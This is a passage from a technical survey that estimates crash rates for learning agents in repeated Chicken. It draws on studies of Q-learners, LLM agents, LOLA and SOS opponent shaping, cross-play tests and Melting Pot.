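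Reddi and Vinnicombe tested two layouts. When the agents started face to face, one learned to go straight across and the other to step aside first. When their paths crossed at right angles, one went straight while the other waited for it to pass. Both layouts were symmetric, so neither agent had an advantage. The agent that happened to find its target first became the one that went straight. It then shortened its route to avoid the time penalty, and the other agent had to learn to avoid it.

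This order of events fits the account of non-stationarity above. Once one agent has a reliable route, its behaviour changes little, and the other agent learns from new data in which its partner consistently does not give way. If both had found their targets at about the same time, each might have learned a direct route before learning to expect the other. The paper does not report whether this happened.

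Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report the collision frequency, the exploration rate or the number of training runs. Their experiment therefore shows that deep Q-networks can settle into roles, with one going straight and the other yielding, but not how often they crash before then or how reliably they settle. Reddi and Vinnicombe published their code, so another researcher could repeat the training and count the crashes.

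The ε/2 formulas above would not predict that count. Crossing the grid takes about 63 moves, so with ε = 0.1 each agent would make around six random moves per episode. Most of these would happen too far from the other agent to cause a crash. The chance of an accidental crash depends on how closely the agents pass each other, and an agent that learns while its partner is still making random moves has a reason to leave a wider gap.

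### Repeated Chicken with two rounds of memory

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* reports how often agents swerved in repeated Chicken, but not how often they crashed. All the players were programs, including the ones labelled human. The "AI" agents and the "learning humans" were both Q-learners that stored their estimates in a table rather than a neural network. The learning humans adjusted those estimates using prospect theory before choosing a move. A third type, the "aware human", was given the payoffs and did not learn.

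The payoffs were T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10, so q* is 1/10. The paper gives the mixed equilibrium as (0.9, 0.9), where each number is the probability that a player takes the first action in the payoff table. Each player gets 0 when both choose that action and −10 when both choose the other, so the first action is swerving.

Agents with no memory mostly settled on a fixed action, although a few pairs ended up near (0.95, 0.5). Agents that remembered the last two rounds mixed more often. Some of their results again matched fixed roles, and others clustered near (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6). The figures below follow from these probabilities and are not in the paper.

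| Swerving probabilities | Crash rate if the agents act independently | Possible range of crash rates | Average payoff if they act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 (mixed equilibrium) | 1% | 0–10% | −0.1 |
| 0.95, 0.5 | 2.5% | 0–5% | −0.25 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 4% | 0–20% | −0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 16% | 0–40% | −1.6 |

The agents' choices may not be independent in the last two rows, because both agents remember the same two rounds and can use them to coordinate. For example, two agents that each swerve 60% of the time never crash if both swerve in 20% of rounds and they take turns going straight in the other 80%.

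The reported payoffs also count against a crash rate of 16%. In two of the three versions of the experiment, both learners in pairs with memory ended up with rewards close to 0, whereas a pair that crashed in 16% of rounds would average −1.6 each. A crash rate of 4% is harder to rule out, because the paper gives no exact averages in its text and a payoff of −0.4 might still count as close to 0 in a game where a crash has a payoff of −10.

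Some of the crashes must also have been accidents, because the learners were still exploring in the last 5,000 of their 50,000 steps, which the averages cover. According to the paper, ε fell from 0.3 to 0.01, but the listed decay of 0.5% per episode over 500 episodes would leave it at about 0.024. With that decay, ε would have averaged about 0.028 over the last 5,000 steps, enough to make a pair of learners with fixed roles crash in 1.4% of rounds, more than the 1% expected at the mixed equilibrium.

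Two aware humans crashed in every round. Each one worked out the partner's best reply to each of its own actions, then picked the action with the higher payoff. If it went straight, the partner's best reply was to swerve, which would earn it 1. If it swerved, the partner would go straight and it would lose 1. Both therefore went straight, each expecting the other to swerve, and they kept doing so because neither learned from the result. Learners paired with an aware human had to adapt by swerving.

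### Crashes early in training

Older research on repeated games offers some evidence that crashes happen mostly in the early rounds. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested S++, an algorithm that is not a deep reinforcement learner, against people, other algorithms and itself. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, some of which try to lead the partner and others to follow, based on the payoffs it has come to expect and its models of the partner.

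Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used a version of Chicken with T = 1, R = 0.84, S = 0.33 and P = 0, so the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium is 10.7%. When two copies of S++ played each other, both spent the early rounds trying to bully the other into yielding. When this failed, they began to learn to swerve together, which sometimes took more than 50 rounds. The paper does not report crashes. Two agents that both try to bully will go straight at the same time in at least some rounds, and the paper describes the early payoffs as rather poor, but we can't calculate a crash rate from this.

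The study covered only the first 50 rounds of each game, so in some pairings it ended before S++ had finished adapting. In those pairings, the crash rate depends heavily on how many rounds are counted. A pair that crashed in 25% of its first 50 rounds and never again would have a crash rate of 1.25% over 1,000 rounds.

Crashes can also peak later. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues started two hawk–dove learners with a 10% chance each of going straight, which gives a crash rate of 1%. Both chances moved towards 50% before one learner settled on going straight and the other on swerving, so the crash rate rose to somewhere near 25% and then fell almost to zero.

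The pair stayed near the peak for longer when the agents played more rounds between updates, because larger batches average out the chance differences that separate them. The number of updates needed to settle grew only with the logarithm of the batch size, but each update covered more rounds. A pair that learns from large batches can therefore crash many more times before it settles, even if its final crash rate is the same. Counting crashes in successive blocks of rounds would show the peak, which a single average over the whole training run would hide.

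## Testing agents that were trained together

After training, a researcher can freeze both agents, switch off their exploration and have the same pair keep playing. Any remaining crashes come from what the agents learned. Naive learners should rarely crash, because each agent in a crashing pair would earn more by swerving. Agents that try to steer each other's learning are less predictable, and some crash in almost every round.

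### Two naive learners

A crash is unstable for two naive learners, but they can take a long time to leave it. The one-parameter learner described earlier multiplies its payoff slope by x(1 − x), which is tiny when it almost always goes straight. With Hutter's payoffs and a learning rate of 1, two of these learners need about 33 updates to leave the crash if each starts by going straight 99.9% of the time, and about 33,000 if each starts at 99.9999%. A pair can therefore still be crashing at test time because its learning has stalled.

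### Language models trained on repeated Chicken

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used far larger learners. Each agent was a copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model, trained with PPO by adjusting a small set of added weights. The prompt described the payoffs and, after the first round, the previous moves. The model answered with a single letter, S for swerve or G for go straight.

The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = −5, so q* is 1/7 and the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium is 2.0%. The researchers trained ten pairs of naive learners in separate runs, then had each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. The models still sampled their answers during these tests, so any randomness left in their policies could cause crashes.

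Every run ended with one model going straight and the other swerving. The average reward was 2.00 ± 0.58 for each seat, so each seat went straight in five of the ten runs. Two models that always swerved would also average 2.00, but their rewards would not vary between runs. The researchers call the 0.58 a standard deviation in the text and a 95% confidence interval in the results table. The table is correct, because five runs at 1 and five at 3 have a standard deviation of about 1 and a 95% interval for the mean of about ±0.6.

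The paper plots how often each outcome occurred during training but gives no crash rates. The average rewards determine them, because the two players' rewards total −10 in a crash and 4 in every other outcome. The crash rate is therefore (4 − S) / 14, where S is the sum of the two players' average rewards. The ranges below allow for rounding in the published averages.

| Pair tested | Runs | Average rewards | Crash rate |
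|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 10 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0–0.07% |
| Two naive learners, the first with a longer record of play | 5 | 2.60 and 1.38 | 0.07–0.21% |
| The same, with different letters for the second player's actions | 5 | 1.00 and 3.00 | 0–0.07% |
| Shaper and naive learner | 5 | 2.98 and 1.01 | 0–0.14% |
| Shaper and naive learner, actions listed in reverse order | 5 | 2.77 and 1.23 | 0–0.07% |

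The main results exclude rounds in which either model made an illegal move. About 1% of moves were illegal, so illegal moves were more common than crashes.

The second and third rows show how much the models' play before training affects which one ends up going straight. In both rows, one model also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the game. In the second row, this model ended up going straight in four of the five runs. The extra information may not be the reason, because before any training this model already went straight while the other swerved in 40% of rounds. In the third row, the researchers changed the letters for the other model's actions to N and M. The better-informed model then swerved while the other went straight in 46% of the opening rounds, and it ended up swerving in every run.

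In the last two rows, a shaper and a naive learner play five games in a row. The naive learner updates after each game. The shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward, and its prompt includes a running count of outcomes across the games. This lets it learn how its behaviour in one game affects its partner's play in later ones. Early in training, the shaper swerved much less often, which forced the naive learner to yield.

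The shaper also beat naive learners that started out swerving about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning between 2.95 and 3.00 per round. The exception was when the prompt listed the actions in reverse order. Both models then started out swerving in about 99% of rounds, and in one run they never learned to do anything else, even though the researchers had added a reward for varied play.

All these pairs contained at least one naive learner, which could give way. The paper does not test two shapers against each other.

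### How LOLA and SOS work

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is a method for agents that account for their partner's learning. The first agent has parameter a and average payoff V₁, and its partner has parameter b and average payoff V₂. The first agent updates a in three steps.

First, it predicts the partner's next update, assuming that the partner is a naive learner:

b′ = b + η · ∂V₂/∂b

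Here η is the look-ahead rate, which may differ from the partner's real learning rate. The agent then computes its own payoff against the predicted partner, V₁(a, b′), and moves a in the direction that raises this payoff.

Changing a affects the payoff in two ways. It changes how well the agent does against the predicted partner, and it changes the prediction itself, because the partner's gradient depends on a. If η is small, the combined gradient is approximately

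∂V₁/∂a + η · (∂V₂/∂b) · (∂²V₁/∂a∂b) + η · (∂V₁/∂b) · (∂²V₂/∂a∂b).

The first term is the naive gradient. The second, the anticipation term, accounts for the partner's update, and the third, the shaping term, accounts for the agent's influence on that update. This formula is the first-order (Taylor) version of LOLA, while exact LOLA differentiates V₁(a, b′) directly. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* used a first-order version with only the naive and shaping terms. Hutter and *COLA* also include the anticipation term.

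In Chicken, both added terms can push an agent towards going straight. The anticipation term does so whenever the partner's gradient points towards swerving, because going straight has a higher payoff against a partner that is about to swerve. The shaping term always does so, because the agent's payoff falls when its partner goes straight more often, and the agent can discourage this by going straight more often itself. If both agents use the method, each tries to discourage the other in this way.

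Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, tries to prevent this by multiplying the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1, recalculated at every update. The naive and anticipation terms add up to the look-ahead gradient. If the shaping term points against this gradient, p shrinks the term so that it cannot reverse the gradient. With one parameter and the recommended settings, shaping can then cancel at most half of the gradient. p also shrinks towards zero when the naive gradient does, so that shaping doesn't push the agents away from a point where naive learners would settle.

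### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter tested both methods on agents that were transparent to each other, meaning each could predict how the other would act towards it. Each agent had four probabilities. One set how often it relied on this prediction, and the other three set how often it swerved without a prediction, after predicting a swerve, and after predicting that its partner would go straight. Each agent ignored its prediction at least 0.1% of the time so they wouldn't keep predicting each other forever.

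The payoffs were 40, 30, 0 and −30. Each pair made 1,000 gradient steps at a learning rate of 1, with 100 runs per setting and look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100. Hutter plotted the probabilities of the four outcomes without tabulating them, but the text describes the main results:

| Both agents use | Low look-ahead rate | Intermediate rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOLA | One yields | Mutual swerving is the most likely outcome at some rates | No general move to crashing |
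| Exact SOS | One yields | One yields | One yields |
| First-order LOLA | One yields | Not described separately | Crash |
| First-order SOS | One yields | Not described separately | Crash |

The "most likely" outcome here may occur in half the runs or fewer, because the two outcomes in which one player yields count separately. At a look-ahead rate of 1, exact LOLA agents averaged 22.5 ± 3.6 each. If none of them crashed, that average would mean both agents swerved in about a quarter of runs. The averages at rates of 3, 10 and 30 were 21.2, 19.9 and 19.7, close to the 20 that a pair averages when one always yields.

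When the two agents had different look-ahead rates, one could often force the other to yield. An exact LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against a partner with a rate of 1, 39.4 against a rate of 10 and 38.8 against a rate of 30. The maximum is 40 and a crash scores 70 less, so the agent crashed at most 0.9% of the time against the partner with a rate of 10. An SOS agent with a rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1 by moving towards going straight whatever its partner did, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

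Hutter also tried an infinitely repeated version of the game, with agents that remembered the previous round instead of predicting each other. Across a wide range of look-ahead rates, mutual swerving was more common than in the single-round game.

### One step of a misjudged prediction

A single update shows how the first-order versions go wrong. In a simplified case without transparency, each agent has one parameter, the log-odds of going straight. Both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight and use Hutter's payoffs, a learning rate of 1 and a look-ahead rate of 10.

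As in the earlier example with these payoffs, the partner's naive gradient is −2.5. With a look-ahead rate of 10, the first agent predicts that the partner's log-odds will fall by 25. The first-order version converts this into a probability by drawing a straight line from the current point. At 50%, each unit of log-odds is worth 0.25 in probability, so the estimated chance of the partner going straight is

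0.5 − 25 × 0.25 = −5.75.

The formula uses −5.75 as a probability, even though probabilities can't be negative. The agent's estimated slope becomes 10 − 40 × (−5.75) = +240, a huge incentive to go straight. The exact version passes the predicted log-odds through the sigmoid function, which gives a probability just above zero. Its slope can never exceed +10, the gain from going straight against a player who always swerves.

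| After one update | First-order LOLA | Exact LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's predicted chance of going straight | −5.75 | Just above 0 |
| Estimated payoff slope | +240 | +10 |
| Change in log-odds from the naive and anticipation terms | +60 | +2.5 |
| Change in log-odds from shaping | +312.5 | Practically 0 |
| Each agent's new chance of going straight | Practically 100% | 92% |
| Crash rate | Practically 100% | 85% |

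With exact LOLA, each agent also wrongly expects the other to swerve, but the exact agents can still learn from the mistake. If they start with log-odds of 0.1 and −0.1 instead of zero, they crash in more than three quarters of rounds for about 16 updates, and then one of them yields.

The first-order agents are stuck because their log-odds are now about 372. At that value, x(1 − x) is so small that even naive learners would need around 10¹⁶⁰ updates to get away from the crash. In practice, a computer would round the gradient to zero. The crash still isn't an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by swerving, but the pair would crash in every round if tested after any realistic amount of further training.

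SOS does no better in this example. The anticipation term has already turned the look-ahead gradient towards going straight, and the shaping term also points that way, so p stays at 1. Hutter also attributes the crashes in the full experiment to SOS checking the shaping term against the look-ahead gradient instead of the naive one.

The check works at lower look-ahead rates. Suppose both agents already go straight 90% of the time. The table shows how much each term adds to the log-odds of going straight, so a negative total moves the agent towards swerving.

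| Term | Look-ahead rate 1 | Look-ahead rate 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −2.34 | −2.34 |
| Anticipation | +0.76 | +7.58 |
| Shaping, before SOS reduces it | +1.92 | +19.25 |
| First-order LOLA total | +0.34 | +24.49 |
| First-order SOS total | −0.79 | +24.49 |

At a rate of 1, LOLA moves both agents closer to crashing, while SOS cuts the shaping term to about 41% of its size and moves them away from it. At a rate of 10, the anticipation term alone outweighs the naive gradient, so SOS makes no correction.

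### The same failure with a crash payoff of −100

*COLA* provides a second test, with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues also use: T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed. Exact LOLA swerved, and so did three other methods:

- Higher-order LOLA replaces the assumption of a naive partner. At second order, an agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA, at third order that its partner uses second-order LOLA, and so on.
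- COLA, or Consistent LOLA, trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each agent correctly predicts the other's. This avoids working through the orders one by one.
- Competitive gradient descent, or CGD, chooses both updates together as the equilibrium of a simplified local game. It anticipates the partner's update but does not try to shape it.

The harsher crash payoff makes the predicted steps large even at a rate of 0.5, which is well below Hutter's 10. The same one-parameter calculation, again with both players starting at 50%, shows where the two versions of LOLA differ. *COLA* also used a rate of 0.04 in this game.

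| Look-ahead rate | Partner's predicted chance of going straight, first-order | Exact | Estimated slope, first-order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 37.8% | 38.0% | −36.8 | −37.0 |
| 0.5 | −103% | 0.2% | +104 | +0.8 |

At the lower rate, the linear estimate is nearly correct, and both versions produce a strong incentive to swerve. At the higher rate, only the first-order version predicts a large gain from going straight.

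CGD also uses a local approximation, but each agent's predicted update accounts for the other's. If both were about to swerve much more, each would have less reason to do so, so CGD computes a smaller step for both. From the same 50% start and at a rate of 0.5, CGD lowers each agent's log-odds of going straight by about 1.5, to a probability of 18%. First-order LOLA raises the log-odds by about 33.

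Exact LOLA makes the same false assumption as first-order LOLA, that its partner is a naive learner, yet it swerved. The difference in this test therefore came from first-order LOLA's straight-line estimate. According to *COLA*, Chicken was the only game in the study where the two versions learned to behave differently. The researchers also proved that, in a different game, agents with consistent updates can push each other away from a good stable outcome even though they predict each other correctly.

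Lu and colleagues' average of −85.96 for two LOLA agents is another sign of frequent crashes with these payoffs. All these LOLA and SOS results come from policies with a handful of parameters. COLA uses neural networks to calculate the updates, not to play the game, and the COLA researchers left deep reinforcement learning to future work.

### Later opponent-shaping methods

Opponent-shaping agents were still crashing into each other in late 2026. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on repeated Chicken with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. They ran 128 trials for each pair of training runs, and each trial lasted 50 matches of 20 rounds. The agents could adapt throughout a trial, so the scores include crashes that happened while they were learning.

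Two of the methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, use neural networks trained over many matches to influence a partner that learns between matches. Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, and SHAPER is a simplified successor with a recurrent network that remembers earlier play. Lee and colleagues trained both against naive learners. M-FOS then averaged 3.94 against a naive learner in Chicken, close to the 4 it would get by going straight against a partner that always swerves.

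That habit fails when both agents have it. Against each other, M-FOS and SHAPER averaged 0.06 and 0.26 points per round, or 0.32 combined. A round without a crash gives the players a combined 5 points if one swerves and 6 if both do, so these two crashed in about 94% of rounds.

Each method also played against copies of itself. Lee and colleagues report these results on a scale where 0 is the worst method's average and 1 is the best one's. The best was their own method, DUOS, which averaged about 2.92 per round. If the worst, SHAPER, crashed in almost every round and so averaged close to 0, the other scores can be converted into approximate crash rates:

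| Method, playing a copy of itself | Published score | Approximate crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 0.000 | Close to 100% (assumed) |
| M-FOS | 0.073 | 91–93% |
| POLA-OM* | 0.079 | 91–92% |
| LOLA-OM | 0.516 | 40–50% |
| Naive learner | 0.848 | 1–17% |
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0–3% |

The crash rates are ranges because the average score doesn't show how many of the rounds without a crash ended with both agents swerving. If SHAPER averaged 0.16, the mean of the two scores in its games with M-FOS, the figures for M-FOS, POLA-OM* and LOLA-OM would fall by a few percentage points. The naive learners' score is close to what they would get if one of them always yielded, so their true crash rate is probably near the bottom of its range.

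LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's policy from the partner's moves. POLA-OM* is a later, related method that limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in one update. Both predict a naive partner's next step and learn during the trial, without earlier training. Their low scores show that crashes are not confined to the first-order formulas with a payoff of −100, but Lee and colleagues do not identify the cause for these two methods. For M-FOS and SHAPER, they suggest that training only against naive learners taught the agents mainly to exploit their partners.

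DUOS also uses neural networks, but one network learns the update rule and another plays the game. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves and rewards observed so far. Lee and colleagues trained the version in the table on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and tested it on Chicken without further training of the rule. Games between copies of DUOS received 40% of the training weight at first and 30% later.

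In those games, each copy received credit for the average of both players' payoffs instead of its own. This directly rewarded the rule for finding outcomes that were good for the pair, while M-FOS and SHAPER had no such reward. The low crash rate therefore does not show that agents pursuing only their own payoffs would learn to avoid crashing. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a version of the rule on Chicken entirely through games between copies. Starting from random policies, its agents learned to swerve together within 12 matches.

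## Testing agents with strangers and in populations

Two agents that never crash with each other may have settled which of them yields, and that arrangement holds only for that pair. If an agent that learned to go straight in one training run meets an agent that learned the same in another, neither is used to yielding. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from different training runs.

### From 0% to 25%

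Suppose every training run ends with one player always swerving and the other always going straight, and the first and second players are equally likely to be the one that swerves. If the first player from one run is paired with the second player from another, each goes straight with probability 1/2, independently of the other. On average, 25% of these pairs crash every round, 25% both swerve every round, and in the remaining 50% only one player swerves.

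The 25% crash rate doesn't depend on the payoffs, so cross-play lowers the players' payoffs most when a crash is severe. Under Lu and colleagues' payoffs, the players would average −25 each with strangers, compared with 0 in their original pairs and −0.01 at the mixed equilibrium.

The naive language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* fit this description, since the player in each seat went straight in five of the ten runs. Matching each first player with the second players from the other nine runs gives 90 pairings. Five first players and five second players always go straight, so 25 of the 90 pairings, or 27.8%, would match two players who go straight. This is above 25% because it excludes the ten original pairs, none of which crash. If the models kept playing as they had, their average reward would fall from 2.00 to about 0.06.

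The crash rate is lower if the roles fall unevenly:

| Runs out of ten in which the first player goes straight | Cross-run pairings that crash |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27.8% |
| 6 | 26.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

The models' starting habits can lead the same player to go straight in most runs. In the experiment where the first player also saw a running count of outcomes, that player went straight in four of five runs, so 4 of the 20 cross-run pairings would crash. In the experiment where the second player used different letters for its actions, the second player went straight in all five runs, so no cross-run pairings would crash. But if first players from the running-count experiment met second players from the different-letters experiment, each keeping its own letters, 20 of the 25 pairings would crash. A low cross-play crash rate therefore applies only to strangers trained in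 the same way.

The paper's tests pair only models trained together, so all these cross-play figures are calculated, not measured. The real crash rate could be lower, because each model observes the previous round and might swerve after a crash. If two models that go straight were paired and one swerved from then on after the first crash, they would crash in one round out of 20, or 5%. The average over all 90 pairings would then be 1.4%.

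Reacting to a crash doesn't help if both models react in the same way. Two models that swerve after every crash and go straight after every joint swerve would crash in every other round. Training teaches models little about how to react to a crash, because a pair almost never crashes once the roles are settled.

### Running a cross-play test

To run the test, a researcher freezes the agents from N training runs and switches off exploration. The first player from each run then plays the second player from every run, with any memory of earlier games cleared. Agents should keep the seats they trained in, because the other seat may give them observations they have never seen.

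The result is an N × N matrix of crash rates. The diagonal holds the original pairs, and all the other cells are cross-play. In this invented example, the first player goes straight in runs A and B, and the second player does so in runs C and D:

| First player from | Second player from A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second yields | Second yields | Crash | Crash |
| B | Second yields | Second yields | Crash | Crash |
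| C | Both swerve | Both swerve | First yields | First yields |
| D | Both swerve | Both swerve | First yields | First yields |

The diagonal has a crash rate of 0%, and the other twelve cells average 33%. That average would be the same if every pair of strangers crashed in a third of rounds, but that would be a different problem with a different remedy. The worst cell distinguishes the two cases, because it is 100% here and would be 33% if every pair crashed equally often. Researchers should therefore publish the whole matrix, point out its worst cell and exclude the diagonal from the cross-play average.

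If agents can play in either seat, each can also play against a copy of itself. Four of the eight agents in the example always go straight, and each would crash in every round against its copy.

### Crash rates between learning methods

The tournament run by Lee and colleagues is a broader kind of cross-play, in which the strangers also use different learning methods. Besides the methods described earlier, it included Reciprocator, which gives an agent extra rewards tied to its partner's returns. Crashes again occurred during learning.

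Lee and colleagues published both players' average rewards for every pairing, but no crash counts. As in the self-play results, the combined reward limits what the crash rate can be. The gap between the two averages also sets a minimum for how often one player went straight alone. Together, these constraints give the following crash rates:

| | SHAPER | POLA-OM* | LOLA-OM | DUOS | Reciprocator | Naive learner |
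|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 94% | 95–96% | 90% | 92% | 19% | 2% |
| SHAPER | | 97% | 94% | 93% | 18% | 2% |
| POLA-OM* | | | 82–84% | 75–78% | 27–28% | 2% |
| LOLA-OM | | | | 0–16% | 0–15% | 0–3% |
| DUOS | | | | | 14–25% | 0–3% |
| Reciprocator | | | | | | 5–17% |

The highest crash rate was 97%, for SHAPER against POLA-OM*. M-FOS, SHAPER and POLA-OM* each crashed in only about 2% of rounds with naive learners, so testing only against naive learners would not have revealed the problem. These three also had the lowest average scores, about 1.34 to 1.35 per round. Reciprocator had the highest at 1.56, followed by the naive learner at 1.53.

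An agent can crash less often and still rank lower in a tournament. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken itself yielded to M-FOS, and this cut the pair's crash rate from 92% to about 3%. In a smaller tournament without SHAPER, the Chicken-trained version scored 2.11 instead of 1.81 but fell from first place to third, because M-FOS and POLA-OM* gained even more from its yielding. A specially trained opponent could also exploit it much more easily.

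Lee and colleagues also paired DUOS agents whose update rules came from different training runs. Pairings within and across runs together averaged 2.92 per round, the same as pairings within runs alone, so the crash rate was no more than about 3%. Each agent started from a random policy and learned during the test, so it had no settled role to bring to a new partner. The earlier caveat about shared credit in their training also applies here.

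### Training in a population

One way to prepare agents for strangers is to train a pool of them together and draw new partners from it for each game. What the agents learn depends on what they can see about each other.

If agents can't tell partners or seats apart, each one effectively plays against the pool's average. The pool then moves towards the mixed equilibrium, like the single population Arigapudi and colleagues describe.

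The pool can reach that average in two ways. Every agent can go straight with probability q*, or a share q* of the agents can always go straight while the rest always swerve. In a large pool, both give a crash rate of q*². In a small pool, the second way leads to fewer crashes because no agent plays against itself. With Hutter's payoffs and a pool of eight, two agents would always go straight, so 1 of the 28 possible pairs would crash. That is 3.6%, compared with 6.25% if every agent mixed.

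If agents can see which seat they are in, they can all follow a rule such as "the first player goes straight", which brings the crash rate to 0%. The rule works for any two members of the pool, including two copies of the same agent. But a second pool might adopt the opposite rule. When agents from the two pools meet, both go straight if the first pool's agent is the first player, and both swerve if it is the second player. Agents from pools with opposite rules therefore crash in half of their games against each other. Two pools have opposite rules half the time, so the expected crash rate between pools is again 25%.

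| Training, with Hutter's payoffs | Crash rate with familiar partners | Expected crash rate with partners from another run |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | 0% | 25% |
| Pool of eight, seats visible | 0% | 25% |
| Pool of eight, no labels, every agent mixes | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Pool of eight, no labels, two always go straight | 3.6% | 6.25% |

If agents keep to what they learned in training, as assumed in these figures, the pools that crash most often with familiar partners crash least often with strangers.

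Agents that recognise individual partners can settle who yields in each pair separately. A pool of eight agents has 28 pairs, and each pair may crash several times before it settles. Once it settles, its crash rate is 0%. The agents' behaviour with a partner they don't recognise depends on whether they met newcomers during training.

### Melting Pot's hawks, doves and retaliators

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested deep reinforcement learners in several games, including Chicken. Melting Pot is a suite of game worlds in which researchers train a group of agents and then test them alongside background players they have never met. The agents don't learn during the tests. The researchers draw each tested agent independently from its group, to penalise groups that rely on a fixed division of roles.

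In the suite's version of Chicken, eight players move around a map collecting red "hawk" and green "dove" items. One player starts an encounter by hitting another with a beam, and the items each has collected determine the payoffs. When each player carries only one colour, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0. With these payoffs, q* is 1/2 and the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium is 25%, the same as for random play.

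The player with the lower reward loses its items and leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the player hit by the beam leaves. Players can't see what others are carrying, but they can watch what others collect and avoid anyone who seems to be playing hawk.

Leibo and colleagues trained groups of eight agents with three deep reinforcement learning methods, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, for a billion steps per agent. All three used networks that process images and remember earlier observations. A second, "prosocial" version of each method shared rewards equally among the players during training. For comparison, the researchers also trained A3C agents directly on most of the tests. The table gives the average total reward per tested agent in an episode:

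| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training group | 15.6 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 22.3 | – |
| Four agents with four players, each mostly hawk or mostly dove | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| One agent with seven doves | 70.2 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 26.4 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 98.9 |
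| Five agents with three hawks | 11.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| One agent with seven players who seek out doves to exploit | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Two agents with six retaliators | 30.1 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Eight copies of one agent | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.5 | – |

The retaliators play dove until a partner plays hawk against them, then try to play hawk against everyone for the rest of the episode. Even so, the selfish agents earned more from them than the prosocial agents did.

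The prosocial agents did best in their own groups but lost more than half of their reward when three hawks joined. The selfish agents lost between a quarter and a third. But a lower reward doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because an agent that yields to a hawk earns 2 instead of 3 and then misses 200 steps in which it could have had other encounters.

The last row gives some evidence that these agents hadn't divided into fixed roles as the language models did. If a selfish group had split into four permanent hawks and four permanent doves, filling the game with copies of one agent would produce either eight hawks or eight doves. With equally frequent encounters, the average reward would fall by about 40%, but it fell by between 1% and 8%.

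Leibo and colleagues did not publish a count of hawk–hawk encounters, and the count can't be worked out from the rewards. A crash between two pure hawks gives a reward of 0, the same as having no encounter, and the number of encounters is unknown and varies widely between tests. A reward of 70.2 with seven doves requires at least 14 encounters, even if every one gave the maximum of 5.

The estimated crash rate for the selfish A3C agents depends heavily on how many encounters they had. If the prosocial A3C agents always swerved together, they earned their 23.8 points from about eight encounters each. If the selfish agents had just as many, they crashed in 34–44% of them. But they could also have earned their 15.6 points without crashing, from four or five encounters each, if one player yielded every time.

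Mixed inventories also make crashes harder to count. A player with three red items and one green plays hawk with a weight of 75%, and the game rewards players with the weighted average of the four possible outcomes instead of drawing one of them. When two such players meet, the crash outcome has a weight of 56%. A researcher must therefore either average the crash weights over all encounters or set a threshold above which an encounter counts as a crash. The suite is open source and its games emit an event for each encounter, so a researcher could record both inventories and do either.

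Changing the game as well as the partners makes the test harder. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including Chicken, and trains agents on five before testing them on the sixth. Some of the players are teammates with pretrained policies. An agent that crashes often when Chicken is the unseen game may have misjudged its partner or not yet worked out the payoffs.

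### Forecasting a stranger's moves

An agent can also deal with strangers by predicting what they will do. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) adds such a forecast to Q-learning. The agent stores a value for each combination of its own action and its opponent's, then averages those values, weighting each by the forecast probability of the opponent's action.

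This separates how bad a crash is from how likely one is. An ordinary Q-learner has a single estimate for going straight, which it must relearn when its partner changes. The forecasting agent can keep its values and update only the forecast. The simplest forecast is the share of past rounds in which the opponent took each action. Suppose an agent has seen its partner swerve in 20 rounds and then, without resetting the count, meets an opponent that always goes straight. With Hutter's payoffs, it would crash seven times before its forecast of the opponent going straight passed 25% and it began to swerve. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, it would begin to swerve after one crash.

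Two forecasting agents can still crash often if both start with the same counts and always pick the action with the higher expected payoff, because they then make the same choice in every round. Both go straight while their forecast is below q* and swerve while it is above. Each ends up going straight in a share q* of rounds, always at the same time as the other, so the crash rate is q* instead of q*². With Hutter's payoffs, that is 25% instead of 6.25%. A small difference in their starting counts usually breaks the tie, after which one keeps going straight and the other keeps swerving.

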